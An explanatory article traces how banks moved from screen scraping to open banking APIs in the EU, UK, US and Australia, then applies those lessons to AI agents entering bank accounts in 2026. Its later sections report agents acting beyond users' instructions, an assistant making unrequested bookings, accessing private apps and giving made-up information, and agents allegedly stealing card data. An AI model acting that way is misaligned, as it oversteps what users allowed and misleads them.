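# What the shift from screen scraping to open banking APIs teaches about governing AI agents

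## What was screen scraping, and how does an open banking API differ?

Screen scraping and open banking APIs are two ways for an outside app to reach a customer's bank account. In screen scraping, software logs in to the bank's website with the customer's username and password and reads or acts on the pages meant for the customer. An API (application programming interface) is a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. In open banking, customers let outside firms read their account data or start payments through interfaces that the bank provides. Apps for budgeting, lending, tax preparation and payments rely on these connections, and both methods are still in use.

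Any such connection involves the customer, the bank that holds the account, and a third party, which is a firm or app that acts with the customer's permission. According to *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2023), a proposed rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), at least 100 million American consumers had given a third party access to their accounts. The agency estimated that third parties accessed accounts, or tried to, between 50 billion and 100 billion times in 2022.

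An app often connects to banks through an aggregator, a third party that links many apps to many banks. The app then needs only one link to reach them all. The United States has more than nine thousand banks and credit unions and, by the CFPB's estimate, as many as ten thousand third parties. If every app built its own link to every bank, there would be some ninety million links to maintain. Plaid, an aggregator, advertised connections to over 12,000 institutions in September 2023. Sometimes one company runs both the app and the aggregator. Zehner (2022) describes how Intuit, the parent of the widely used budgeting service Mint.com, collected the transactions that Mint then displayed.

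### The budgeting app with a password

A customer installs a budgeting app to sort each month's spending into categories. Under screen scraping, the app shows a form where the customer picks a bank from a list and types in the username and password for that bank. The app passes both to the aggregator, which stores them. The aggregator's software uses them to log in to the bank's website and reach the pages the customer would see. It copies the balance and transactions from those pages, converts them to a consistent format and sends them to the app. Because a budget needs current figures, the software logs in again at intervals for as long as the connection lasts.

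Screen scraping arose because banks had websites but offered very few other ways for outside software to get customers' data. According to figures cited by the CFPB, the number of Americans banking online grew from 14 million in 2000 to 53 million in 2004, and software could read the same pages that customers did. Some interfaces for outside developers appeared in the early 2000s, but a bank could decide not to build one, and then using the customer's password was the only practical way for outside software to get the data. Scraping required no contract with the bank or work on its part, and aggregators often did not ask permission.

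Screen scraping also worked, up to a point. The CFPB credits widespread scraping with the quick growth of open banking in the United States, and *Open Banking* (Lux and Zhao, 2025) cites an industry estimate that in 2020, 60 to 85 million Americans were using services that scraped. Many of these customers got what they wanted by breaking their agreement with the bank. Customers had generally agreed not to share their login details with anyone, according to *Open Banking, APIs, and Liability Issues*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

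Services other than budgeting apps also requested customers' bank passwords. In 2023 a blogger at the Atlanta Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, tried to set up automatic rent payments on a landlord's portal and was asked for their online banking password. The blogger refused and set up a bill payment through the bank instead, expecting the bank to mail the landlord a paper check.

### The same app with an API

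Bank APIs typically use OAuth 2.0, a general internet standard for giving one service access to another without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the steps, which run as follows for the budgeting app.

1. The customer picks a bank in the app, and the app sends the customer to the bank's own login page.
2. The customer logs in there. Neither the app nor the aggregator sees the password.
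3. The bank asks what the app may have. The customer picks the accounts and approves, say, balances and transactions.
4. The bank sends the customer back to the app with a code.
5. The app, or the aggregator working for it, presents the code to the bank, proves its own identity and receives an access token.
6. With each later request for data the app presents the token. The bank checks it and returns the figures in a fixed, machine-readable form.

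An access token is a revocable string that lets a third party access a customer's account without the password. The bank issues it after the customer logs in with the bank. The token's scope is the list of data or actions it allows. The code in the fourth step lets the bank check which app is calling. It also lets the bank send the token directly to the app instead of through the customer's browser, where others might get hold of it.

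A token also expires, but the bank may issue a second string, a refresh token, which the app then trades for a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. Access can therefore continue for a long time without another login, unless something limits the permission itself. The final version of the American rule, the CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), limited that permission to one year, after which the third party would have to ask the customer again. A federal court has since put the rule on hold.

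### What the bank can see, limit and stop

With screen scraping, software logs in with the customer's username and password, so the bank sees it as the customer. In *Testimony before the U.S. House Subcommittee on financial institutions and consumer credit*, Rubinstein (2018) explained on behalf of the investment firm Fidelity that an institution could not tell whether a customer had really sent the software or a criminal was using an aggregation service to find out which stolen passwords still worked. With an API, the customer tells the bank directly which third party may have access, and that third party identifies itself when it collects the access token.

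Fidelity was not neutral, since it had announced its own API the year before and wanted aggregators to adopt it. Its testimony also lists dangers without counting any thefts. But Fidelity ran an aggregator too, so it had something to lose from strict rules on access. The main complaints also have support outside Fidelity's testimony. Six years earlier, Hardt had described much the same problems with sharing passwords on the internet in general, using a photo-printing service as the example.

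One of those faults is that a password gives the app access to everything in the account. The customer can't restrict the app to some of the data or to a period of time, so only the firm's own restraint limits what its scraper copies. Rubinstein gave the example of a budgeting app that could see the customer's date of birth and the names and birth dates of the customer's children, which call centers use to verify a caller's identity. With a token, the bank enforces the scope of access and can refuse any request outside it. But once the budgeting app has the transactions, only law or contract, not the token, can stop it from selling them.

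To stop an app from scraping, the customer has to change their bank password, which also cuts off every other app that uses it. Deleting the app from the phone does not stop the scraping, although Rubinstein said that many customers believe it does. Thieves who break into any company that stores the password can also get access to everything it protects. If they steal a token instead, they get at most the access its scope allows, and the bank can cancel it without affecting the customer's password or other apps.

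Scraping has two more faults, both of which come from using websites designed for people. When a bank redesigns its site, the scraper may stop working until an engineer rewrites it or, worse, may keep working and copy the wrong number. The CFPB lists such errors among the risks to customers. An API returns the balance in a set format that changes only when the bank changes it on purpose. The payments company Stripe's *Screen scraping vs. APIs* gives success rates of up to 99.9% for some API connections, but Stripe sells such connections and offers no comparable figure for scraping. Banks also complained that software logging in over and over takes up capacity on their sites. That complaint is plausible, but it comes mostly from the banks, and neither Rubinstein nor the CFPB quantified it.

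An open banking API makes two separate improvements on screen scraping. The third party uses a token instead of the customer's password, and it receives structured data instead of web pages. Some banks have adopted one without the other. According to the CFPB, some APIs have still taken the customer's password, and some tokens have opened the ordinary customer website. The first arrangement provides reliable data but leaves the password with the third party. The second protects the password, but software still has to extract figures from web pages. Most of the firms and groups that the CFPB heard from regarded both as stopgaps.

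APIs also have a drawback for third parties. A scraper could reach any bank with a website, but an API exists only if the bank builds it, and using it generally means accepting the bank's terms. The change that let banks see, limit and stop third parties therefore also gave banks a chance to keep some out.

### Reading an account and moving money

Read access is permission to see account data, and payment access is permission to move money. A shared password grants both, because a bank's website usually lets the customer do both. The budgeting app in the example doesn't need payment access, but anyone who holds the password has it.

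Tokens made it possible to share account data without also giving the power to move money. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in 2019 that the tokens American banks gave to aggregators provided access to data but could not start a transfer, as a shared password could. Aggregators were already asking for broader access so that apps could pay bills. By then, the European Union's payments law, PSD2, required banks to open their accounts to third parties for payments as well as data, as Lux and Zhao note.

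The two kinds of access overlap somewhat, because an app with read access alone may still get part of what it needs to move money. In the United States, a company that has an account number can often use it to debit the account, which is what the landlord's portal was trying to set up. Lux and Zhao list information for starting payments among the data that the American rule would make banks share.

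### AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps toward a goal its user has set. The budgeting app's scraper follows a script that an engineer wrote for one bank's pages. An agent told to keep the household bills paid works out for itself which pages to open and which buttons to press, and it can do this on a site that nobody prepared it for.

A sanctioned channel is a route that a service provides for agents, where the agent identifies itself and acts under stated permissions. Parts of such channels already exist. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) reports on a link between Plaid and Sierra, which makes AI customer-service agents. During a conversation about refinancing a loan, for example, the agent can ask the customer for permission to connect a bank account.

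People compare agents with screen scrapers because many agents get into bank accounts the same way, with a login the customer has handed over. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, found that banks have trouble telling agents from human customers and that several have begun to restrict them. The comparison also offers some hope of a settlement, since banks that once faced scrapers now grant read access to budgeting apps such as Quicken. However, bank executives worry most about agents that can move money.

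## What made banks and apps change, and how complete was the change?

Banks disliked screen scraping, but an API would cost them money and help firms that competed for their customers. They needed a push, which differed from place to place. The European Union gave third parties a legal right to access accounts. The United Kingdom ordered nine large banks to build and pay for one system. In the United States, banks and aggregators negotiated API access company by company for years before the CFPB issued a rule.

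### The European Union gives third parties a right

The EU adopted its second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, in November 2015, and it applied from January 2018. It regulated two services that scrapers were already providing. An account information service collects a customer's data from one or more banks, and a payment initiation service starts a payment from the customer's account. A firm had to be authorised or registered by a national authority to offer either. Banks then had to give the firm access to any payment account the customer could use online, as long as the customer agreed, even if the firm had no contract with the bank.

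PSD2 left the details of access to technical standards. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, drafted them, and the European Commission adopted them. The standards took effect in September 2019, so for twenty months third parties had a right of access without settled rules on how to use it. From then on, a third party had to identify itself to the bank. The bank could either build a dedicated interface, in practice an API, or open its customer website to third parties that identified themselves. If it built an API, it had to keep the API as available and as fast as its own website, publish quarterly figures on both, and avoid creating obstacles for third parties.

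### The fallback

Third parties worried about APIs breaking down, or banks deliberately letting them run badly. The EBA's draft of the standards, published in February 2017, gave them no other way to access accounts if that happened. After financial technology firms protested, the Commission added a fallback, which became Article 33 of the standards. The EBA had objected that banks would have to pay for two interfaces.

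1. The bank plans for failure when it designs the API. If five requests in a row go unanswered for 30 seconds each, the third party may presume that the API is down.
2. The bank tells third parties what it is doing to restore service and what they can use meanwhile. Both sides report the problem to the national authority.
3. The third party may use the customer website until the API recovers. The bank must make it possible for the third party to identify itself there and to rely on the customer's usual login.
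4. The third party takes only the data its service needs and keeps a log of what it accessed. It also informs the bank, and it must justify its use of the website if the authority asks.

The fallback therefore let software read web pages meant for the customer, as a scraper does, but under the third party's own name.

A bank did not have to provide this second route if its national authority granted it an exemption. To qualify, its API had to meet all the requirements for dedicated interfaces, and the bank had to have fixed any problems without undue delay. Third parties had to have tested the API to their satisfaction and used it widely for at least three months. The authority had to withdraw the exemption if the API failed to meet the interface requirements, or problems went unfixed, for more than two weeks in a row. The bank then had at most two months to set up the fallback.

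This was a sensible incentive, since a bank with a poor API would have to maintain a second interface. But it depended on national authorities noticing poor APIs and acting on them, and many APIs that ran well were still awkward to use.

### Obstacles in the bank APIs

In June 2020, nine months after the standards took effect, the EBA published an opinion on practices that made APIs needlessly hard to use. Some banks made customers prove their identity twice for a single payment, or type a long account number that the bank already had. Others sent customers to a web page to log in with a password, although the same customers could open the bank's own app with a fingerprint. Some banks asked customers to reconfirm their consent to the third party's access, or required third parties to complete extra registration.

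Each of these practices adds a step at which a customer may give up, and the customer may well blame the app. None would register as an outage. Tink's *What the EBA putting its foot down on PSD2 API obstacles* lists more, including trouble getting support and reaching accounts when the customer is not present. Tink is an aggregator and wanted easier access, so its list is partly a list of demands. The EBA had no such interest, but it agreed that obstacles were widespread enough to need enforcement. In its *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on supervisory actions* (2021), it called the practices a breach of law and told national authorities to make banks remove them. Authorities could fine a bank that did not, or take away its exemption from the fallback.

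Disputes continued after the EBA addressed repeated logins in 2020. In 2025 someone asked the EBA whether a bank may require a full login to its mobile app before a payment when the customer has just logged in to share account data.

### A new regulation without the old fallback

EU lawmakers have since agreed to replace PSD2's conduct rules with the Payment Services Regulation. The final compromise text is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to its recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, third parties still face "many unjustified obstacles", and national authorities have enforced PSD2 so differently that a firm could gain by choosing a lenient home country. Because the new law is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, whereas each state had to write PSD2, a directive, into its own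 law.

Under the new text, third parties should use the dedicated interface and always identify themselves when accessing accounts. To keep outages rare and short, the recitals say that banks should normally schedule planned maintenance between midnight and six in the morning and give a month's notice. Banks should repair unplanned failures without undue delay, and the EBA is to set recovery times based on how serious the failure is. These recitals don't mention going back to the customer website as a fallback. A third party whose connection fails would then have to wait for the repair, even though the same text warns that an outage endangers its business.

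The text would also set a higher standard for the API, which should provide at least the account data that customers can see for themselves, let third parties set up standing orders as well as single payments, and perform at least as well as the bank's customer site. The 2019 standards already required equal performance, so the performance clause alone is unlikely to change much. The regulation will also list prohibited obstacles, and this may have more effect, because neither banks nor supervisors have been sure what counts as one.

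National authorities may excuse some banks from building a dedicated interface. A very small bank, for example, may let third parties use its customer interface instead if that is already an API, or may give them no access. If it gives them no access, its customers would have no lawful way to use a budgeting app that needs automatic access.

None of this is law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. At the start of November the European Parliament still had to vote, though the chair of its economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unchanged. According to PwC Legal, the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which means autumn 2028 at the earliest. The fallback in Article 33 remains until then.

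### The United Kingdom orders nine banks to build one system

PSD2 applied in the UK too, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further. In 2016 it concluded that large, long-established banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers, few of whom ever switched. In 2017 it ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts in Great Britain and Northern Ireland, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander, to adopt common API standards. They also had to pay for a separate body, now called Open Banking Limited, to write those standards and oversee the work. The system opened in January 2018.

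PSD2 required banks to provide access but did not prescribe one design, so two banks could meet the same duty with quite different APIs. The order dealt with this problem in the UK, where a third party could build to one standard and reach most of the market. The UK body also publishes monthly performance figures for each bank brand, so a bank with a weak API faces public embarrassment as well as being in breach of the law.

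### The United States leaves it to contracts

In 2010, Section 1033 of the Consumer Financial Protection Act gave American consumers a right to their account data but left the details to the CFPB. The agency asked for information in 2016, held a symposium in 2020 and published a proposed rule in 2023. It issued the final rule in October 2024, fourteen years after the statute.

Meanwhile banks and aggregators made their own agreements. In January 2017, for example, JPMorgan Chase and Intuit agreed that Intuit's customers would share their data through an API instead of handing over their bank passwords. Such agreements depended on banks choosing to build APIs and on both sides accepting the terms, and the CFPB found that both steps had proved difficult. Some banks limited the data they shared to protect their market position, while some third parties wanted more data than their services needed.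 The agency concluded that the resulting standstill favoured a few large aggregators that small apps depended on to reach the banks.

The final rule would have required banks, credit card issuers and certain other payment firms to provide data on request, in a standard machine-readable form and without charge, instead of leaving access to negotiation. Their APIs would have had to answer a minimum share of requests, and the firms could not have unreasonably limited how often a third party asked. Letting a third party scrape would not have counted as compliance. The largest institutions were to comply from April 2026 and the smallest covered ones from April 2030, with some small banks and credit unions exempt. The court put the rule on hold before any of these duties took effect, so American APIs are still largely the product of contracts.

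### Australia legislates and waits for users

Australia created its Consumer Data Right by statute in 2019, and its four biggest banks began sharing data under it in July 2020. Lawmakers intended the scheme to spread across the economy, and it has already reached energy companies. It did not initially ban screen scraping, so apps that already had customers' passwords could keep scraping.

Its use has grown slowly. FF News' *Open Banking Hits New Major Milestone as Adoption Momentum Builds* (March 2026) reports just over 5 billion API calls since the scheme began, including some from the energy sector. The total had risen by about a billion since August 2025. The nine British banks handled 2.81 billion calls in June 2026 alone, for a population about two and a half times as large.

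### How far the traffic moved

The UK has the most detailed public figures. User connections rose from 12.1 million in December 2024 to 16.5 million a year later, according to Joachim, a data scientist at Open Banking Limited. In 2025, API calls grew by 27% to 24 billion and payments by 57% to 351 million. Open Banking Limited counted 18.81 million connections in June 2026, 4.2% fewer than in May.

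Payment Expert (2025) reported "more than 16 million users", as many reports on British open banking do, but this figure counts connections, not people. Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats* explains that the body cannot recognise someone who uses services through more than one bank brand, so a customer who connects a Barclays account and a Lloyds account counts twice. The number of people is therefore lower than the reported figure, but these data don't show by how much.

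Most API calls are for reading data. The nine banks handled 40.16 million payments in June 2026, or one for every 70 calls, though a single payment can take several calls. About a fifth of those payments were variable recurring payments, a British scheme that lets a customer authorise repeated payments of different sizes within set limits. So far, customers mostly use them for "sweeping", or moving money between their own accounts.

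In September 2026 the APIs were available 99.79% of the time, weighted by how much third parties used each function. About 14 million calls failed that month, or 0.48% of the total. Availability varied between banks. Most functions of the API at Coutts, a private bank, had 96.67% availability before weighting, equivalent to a full day's outage in a 30-day month. At Bank of Ireland UK, the function that lists a customer's saved payees was available only 85.13% of the time, weighted by traffic. Mettle, a business account from NatWest, reported no downtime. The banks supply these figures themselves, and *API Performance Stats* has no matching figures for their websites and apps, so we can't tell from it whether the APIs are as reliable.

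The CFPB estimated that there were 50 to 100 billion access attempts in the United States in 2022, counting both scraping and API traffic. The agency considered this far higher than comparable figures from other countries, even per person, though the comparison is rough because a login attempt and an API call are different units. Still, Americans evidently shared their account data on a very large scale without any rule that required banks to help. Much of that sharing relied on scraping, since the CFPB still described password-based scraping as prevalent when it issued the final rule.

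Some scraping also continues because the laws do not cover every account. The EU's new regulation leaves out savings accounts that cannot send money to other people or receive it from them. If a bank doesn't offer those balances through its API, an app that shows a household's whole finances must either scrape them or leave them out. API use has grown in Britain and Australia, but the totals don't measure how much scraping it replaced, because some of the traffic comes from services that did not exist before.

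### Compulsion or commercial interest?

Legal compulsion explains only part of the change. If it explained all of it, countries with a legal duty would have good, busy APIs, and countries without one would have few. In the EU and UK, which had a duty, banks did build interfaces that many would not have built for competitors at their own expense. But the EU also required banks to avoid creating obstacles, and obstacles were still common more than six years after that requirement took effect. Australia also had a duty, but its APIs carried little traffic.

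One likely reason is that European banks have little incentive to do more than the wording of the law requires, since they must provide basic access free of charge, often to firms that hope to win their customers. But an extra login may also result from bad design or caution about fraud, and the EBA's opinions do not establish which explanation applies to a particular bank.

Commercial interest better explains the change in the United States. American banks had no enforceable duty to build APIs, but they built them because they wanted more control over third parties and aggregators wanted more reliable connections. The CFPB saw the banks' growing investment as a sign of customer demand and of established firms' wish to keep some control. But commercial interest produced an uneven system, in which a customer's access depended on whether their bank had an agreement with their app's aggregator.

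The American case doesn't clearly show what banks would do without regulatory pressure, because the statute had existed since 2010 and the CFPB was already asking questions before JPMorgan and Intuit signed their agreement. Banks could reasonably expect a rule and may have preferred to set their own terms first. In the UK, compulsion was not the only cause of change either. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms there, attributes the recent growth largely to account-to-account payments, which businesses and consumers have chosen to adopt.

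Scraping itself probably pushed banks towards APIs as well. Aggregators with customers' passwords could still get into a bank that refused to build an API, and the bank lost the chance to see and limit what they did. The European fallback formalised this pressure by requiring a bank whose API fell short to leave its website open to third parties. On this evidence, a legal duty is the surest way to get an interface built everywhere, but whether third parties then move to it depends on how it compares with the access they already have.

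### Which route should close first?

The EU restricted screen scraping before bank APIs worked as well. From September 2019 a third party could no longer lawfully log in to a payment account as if it were the customer, but in June 2020 the EBA was still describing APIs that required customers to log in extra times and type in account numbers by hand. An aggregator that obeyed the law could therefore end up with a worse service than it had offered by scraping. The fallback helped only in part, because it was meant for APIs that failed, and many of these APIs worked but were tedious to use. It is not known how many customers gave up as a result.

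The United States shows the opposite risk, that of setting no date for scraping to end. Scraping remained available while banks and aggregators argued over terms, and many customers were still handing over their passwords more than a decade after Congress gave them a right to their data.

A better order would be to build the API first, measure it against the customer website, and restrict scraping of the website once the API can do the same things about as reliably. The new EU regulation provides for some of this, including publishing availability figures for the API and the customer site together, but it does not make the end of scraping depend on how the two compare.

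For AI agents the order matters more, because they can always fall back on a browser. Aggregators preferred APIs partly because of the cost of repairing scrapers. An agent can usually handle a redesigned page without help, so its developer has less to gain from moving to a sanctioned channel. The channel must also cover more of what the website does. A budgeting app needed only balances and transactions, but someone may ask an agent to dispute a charge, change an address or cancel a card. If the agent can't do this through the channel, it is likely to open the customer's login page instead.

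Even a good channel sometimes fails. At the British failure rate of 0.48%, an agent that made twenty calls would have at least one fail about 9% of the time, if failures were independent. This is a rough estimate, because real failures tend to cluster and a second try often succeeds. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent does when a call fails, because otherwise it may log in as the customer. It could wait, ask its user, or go to the website and identify itself there, as Article 33 required of third parties.

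A ban would also be harder to enforce against agents than it was against aggregators. A European aggregator that kept scraping in secret risked losing its authorisation, and with it the business, but a customer who runs an agent on a laptop has no authorisation to lose. If the approved channel cannot do what the customer wants, the bank will also have little to offer the customer in return for no longer running the agent through the browser.

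## Are AI agents now where the screen scrapers were?

In October 2026 several large American banks said they were blocking AI agents from their login pages. Like scrapers, the agents generally logged in with a password that the customer had shared against the bank's terms. Unlike the early users of scraping, these customers could already share account data through open banking, so the banks were mostly refusing to let agents act on accounts.

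### Muse and its two ways into an account

Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched a personal assistant called Muse in the United States on 8 September. The user gives it a goal in a chat message, such as booking a trip or getting a bill lowered, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) says the agent can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate. Most uses are free and need no technical skill.

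Muse's finance feature gets its data through Plaid. *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026), a post on the aggregator's blog, lists balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information among the data a user can share. The user chooses whether to connect an account and can manage the connection later on a Plaid website. McGuirk writes that users can also "take action" through Muse, but the Plaid products named in the post all supply information, which in open banking is called read access.

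Muse can also get into a user's accounts through its browser. Meta keeps any password the user shares, including one typed into that browser, in secure storage on the virtual computer where the agent runs. Muse can then use the password without the AI model seeing it. Meta also planned to support 1Password, a password manager, so that Muse could use logins people already had. The announcement doesn't mention bank passwords, but the same method would work on a bank's website unless the bank blocked it. Even so, the bank would receive what looks like an ordinary customer login.

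The same assistant could therefore reach an account as an open banking app does or as a scraper does. The launch affected financial firms before any bank announced a restriction. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, reports that fear of Muse sent shares in the brokerages Charles Schwab and LPL Financial down more than 6% in one session.

### October: banks refuse the password

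On 13 October Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. A spokesperson quoted in Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (2026) said that the bank refuses agents it detects trying to get in with a customer's credentials, but supports data sharing through open banking providers. The bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, described a narrower restriction on the same call as Dimon. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), he said that the bank blocks "some" of the credential-sharing services through which agents can move money. The bank was also working on a safer way to admit agents.

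Bank of America set out its position the next day. It is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for a payment that an agent authorises, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). It wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and it is working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. Citi does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can still give certain open banking providers limited read access. By 19 October, four of the biggest American banks were turning away customers' agents, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

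Albu also reports, citing a person familiar with the discussions, that Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, about the rapid rise in customers using agents for financial transactions. The Fed declined to comment. According to the same account, regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, but it includes no public endorsement from any of them.

Of these firms, only Schwab has published a count. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told investors on 15 October that the firm was blocking agents, and told a conference on 28 October that a particular agent might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. The total for all agents was in the dozens, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a television interview with Wurster. For comparison, the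 CFPB's estimate for 2022 works out at one to two billion third-party access attempts a week across the United States.

Wurster concluded that few clients want to hand their credentials to an agent. He may be right, but Muse was only seven weeks old when he spoke at the conference, and the count covers only the attempts that Schwab recognised, which excludes any agent that passed for a client.

### The Axios report of 22 October

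Before 22 October, the banks had spoken about agents trying to get in. That day, Mills reported for Axios that major banks were finding agents inside customer accounts, that some appeared to be doing things their users had not asked for, and that some had contacted call centres. All of this came from unnamed sources, as did the report that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents.

Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, but wrote only that "some" knew of unauthorised access. EconoTimes notes that Mills did not say each bank had confirmed an incident, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A Chase spokesperson told Axios that customers should not give their passwords to anyone, which neither confirms nor denies an incident. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

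The scope of that denial depends on what "rogue" means, and people have used the word loosely. Wurster used it for any agent that logs in on a client's behalf, including one the client has sent. Hong connects the banks' fears with different events, such as a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. The word can also mean an agent that has its user's permission but goes beyond its instructions. Morgan Stanley could have seen no criminal or disobedient agents even if customers' assistants were logging in for them.

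Mills told CBS News the next day that in many of the cases, customers had given a password to an agent that the bank had not vetted (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026). This is the best-supported part of the story, because it fits what JPMorgan and Schwab have said on the record. The claim that agents exceeded their instructions inside bank accounts is weaker, because banks often cannot tell whether an action came from the user's instructions, according to Mills's sources. An action that looked independent may have been one the customer wanted.

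### November: more agents, and a complaint from inside Meta

Companies kept launching financial assistants despite the restrictions. At the start of November Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, began rolling out a personal finance feature and invited financial firms to help shape it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Invites Banks to Help Shape New Personal Finance Offerings* (2026). Two weeks later Plaid began supplying account data to Instinct, an assistant that Dimon had named alongside Muse as an example of what JPMorgan would keep out. PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026) describes the connection as read-only. The connection gives Instinct a form of access that the banks accept, but a user can still give an agent a password.

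On 20 November, PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reported that Meta employees had complained to the company about Muse. They said it had made a booking and taken other actions they did not request, accessed private apps, and given them made-up information. Employees have little reason to make the product look bad, so their complaints are more credible than a competitor's would be. But the complaints do not concern bank accounts or show how often such incidents happen.

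### Who lets agents do more than read?

In October, the large banks had roughly the same limits on agents. An agent could see account data through an open banking provider, but it could not log in as the customer or move money. Some other firms already allowed agents to do more.

In August the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to AI assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Users can ask them to analyse a portfolio, set up a savings plan or place a trade. Hong reports that the user has to approve each trade and that the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. An assistant can still suggest a bad investment, and a careless user can approve it.

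Schwab is testing a similar approach with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The application can reach only what the connected firm makes available. According to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026), the first phase lets traders connect one AI model, while Schwab handles the login and does not let the model move client money. Schwab planned to add more clients and models in the following months.

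Robinhood, another American brokerage, is more permissive. Cohen reports that it announced in May that customers could connect outside agents that trade shares and make credit card purchases without asking for approval each time. Some smaller banks are also admitting agents. In *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, Yang writes that what an assistant can do will now depend heavily on which bank the customer chooses. What budgeting apps can do in the United States has long varied by bank in the same way.

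These examples also show that the division between read access and payment access is too coarse for agents. Buying shares inside an account is more than reading, but it does not send money to a stranger. Scalable Capital lets agents buy shares but not make such transfers. A bank could draw a similar line, for instance by letting an agent move money only between a customer's own accounts.

### How close is the likeness to scraping?

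The table compares agents that log in with a password with the scrapers that did so before them.

| | Screen scrapers | AI agents in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | The customer's password, usually stored by an aggregator | The customer's password, which the agent's provider may store |
| What the bank sees | What looks like the customer | What looks like the customer, unless the bank detects the agent |
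| Terms of service | Customers had generally agreed not to share login details | Most banks require people to log in themselves |
| What customers lacked | Their account data in other apps | Mainly a way to have software act for them |
| The bank's security worry | Stolen passwords, and no limit on what the software could reach | The same, plus what the agent may decide to do |
| The bank's commercial worry | Apps that competed for its customers | Assistants that could stand between it and its customers |

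AI agents most resemble screen scrapers at the login page. A bank executive told Axios that it was hard to know whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had got in by itself. Rubinstein made a similar complaint about scrapers in 2018. Banks are rapidly rewriting their terms of service, but as with scraping, contract terms do little against software that a bank cannot recognise.

Demand is harder to compare. Scraping became so popular that a bank would have annoyed many customers by blocking it. Schwab's few dozen attempts a week suggest that agents are not nearly as popular yet. But executives told Axios that customers will want agents and that banks need to find a middle ground. For now, a large bank can block agents and upset very few people, so agent providers have less bargaining power than the aggregators had.

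The banks' motives are as mixed as they were with scraping. The security risk is real, but agents could also move idle deposits to accounts that pay more, and Schwab launched its own assistant, Charley, in late September. In an earlier dispute over apps' access to data at Schwab and Fidelity, eMarketer's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown* argued that security and liability are reasonable grounds for shutting out third parties only when a firm lacks the resources to build them another way in. JPMorgan, which earned $15.3 billion in the third quarter, has the resources, but it had had only five weeks since Muse's launch, so it will be fairer to judge the bank by that standard in a year. Brokerages are under less pressure to provide access, because even the CFPB's suspended rule left out investment accounts.

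### What agents do that scrapers did not

A scraper's developer could have told the bank in advance which pages the software would open. Nobody can do that for an agent, because it chooses its own steps. Users may want an agent to do so. Josh Brown, who runs an American advisory firm, wrote in September that Instinct had automatically booked an Uber for an upcoming flight, and he was astonished at how good it was. Meta's employees complained about a booking because they hadn't wanted it. A bank watching the account can't see whether the user wanted a booking.

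Agents also take more actions than scrapers did, and their mistakes can be harder to undo. When a budgeting app's scraper went wrong, the customer usually saw a wrong number, which the next login might correct. If an agent pays the wrong person, someone has to get the money back. According to Mills, banks are preparing for such cases with plans to quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access after an attack or failure.

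The reported calls to call centres are a smaller part of the Axios story, but they may be important. A scraper worked through the website, so a bank could stop it by blocking it there. An agent that fails to log in might phone the bank instead. If it has read the customer's email and documents, it may also know the answers to the call centre's security questions. Mills does not say how many agents phoned, what they asked for or whether any succeeded.

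### The banks' case and the agent providers' case

The banks say that no one can control an outside agent that has a password. InternetUA reports Wurster's argument that neither the client nor the brokerage can fully control what such a system does. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, adds that Schwab does not object to AI as such, but to agents that use a client's credentials and run in Schwab's systems outside its control. The pilot supports this. Dimon is also concerned that there could be thousands of different agents and that a bank cannot vet them all as they arrive.

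Meta answers that the user controls the agent. Muse asks before it makes a purchase or sends an email, and it shows everything it has done and plans to do. A separate agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Users decide which apps Muse can reach and how much it may do in each, and they can disconnect them at any time. Plaid argues that access to financial data makes an assistant more useful. Without someone's actual accounts and debts, McGuirk writes, even a very capable assistant can give only general advice.

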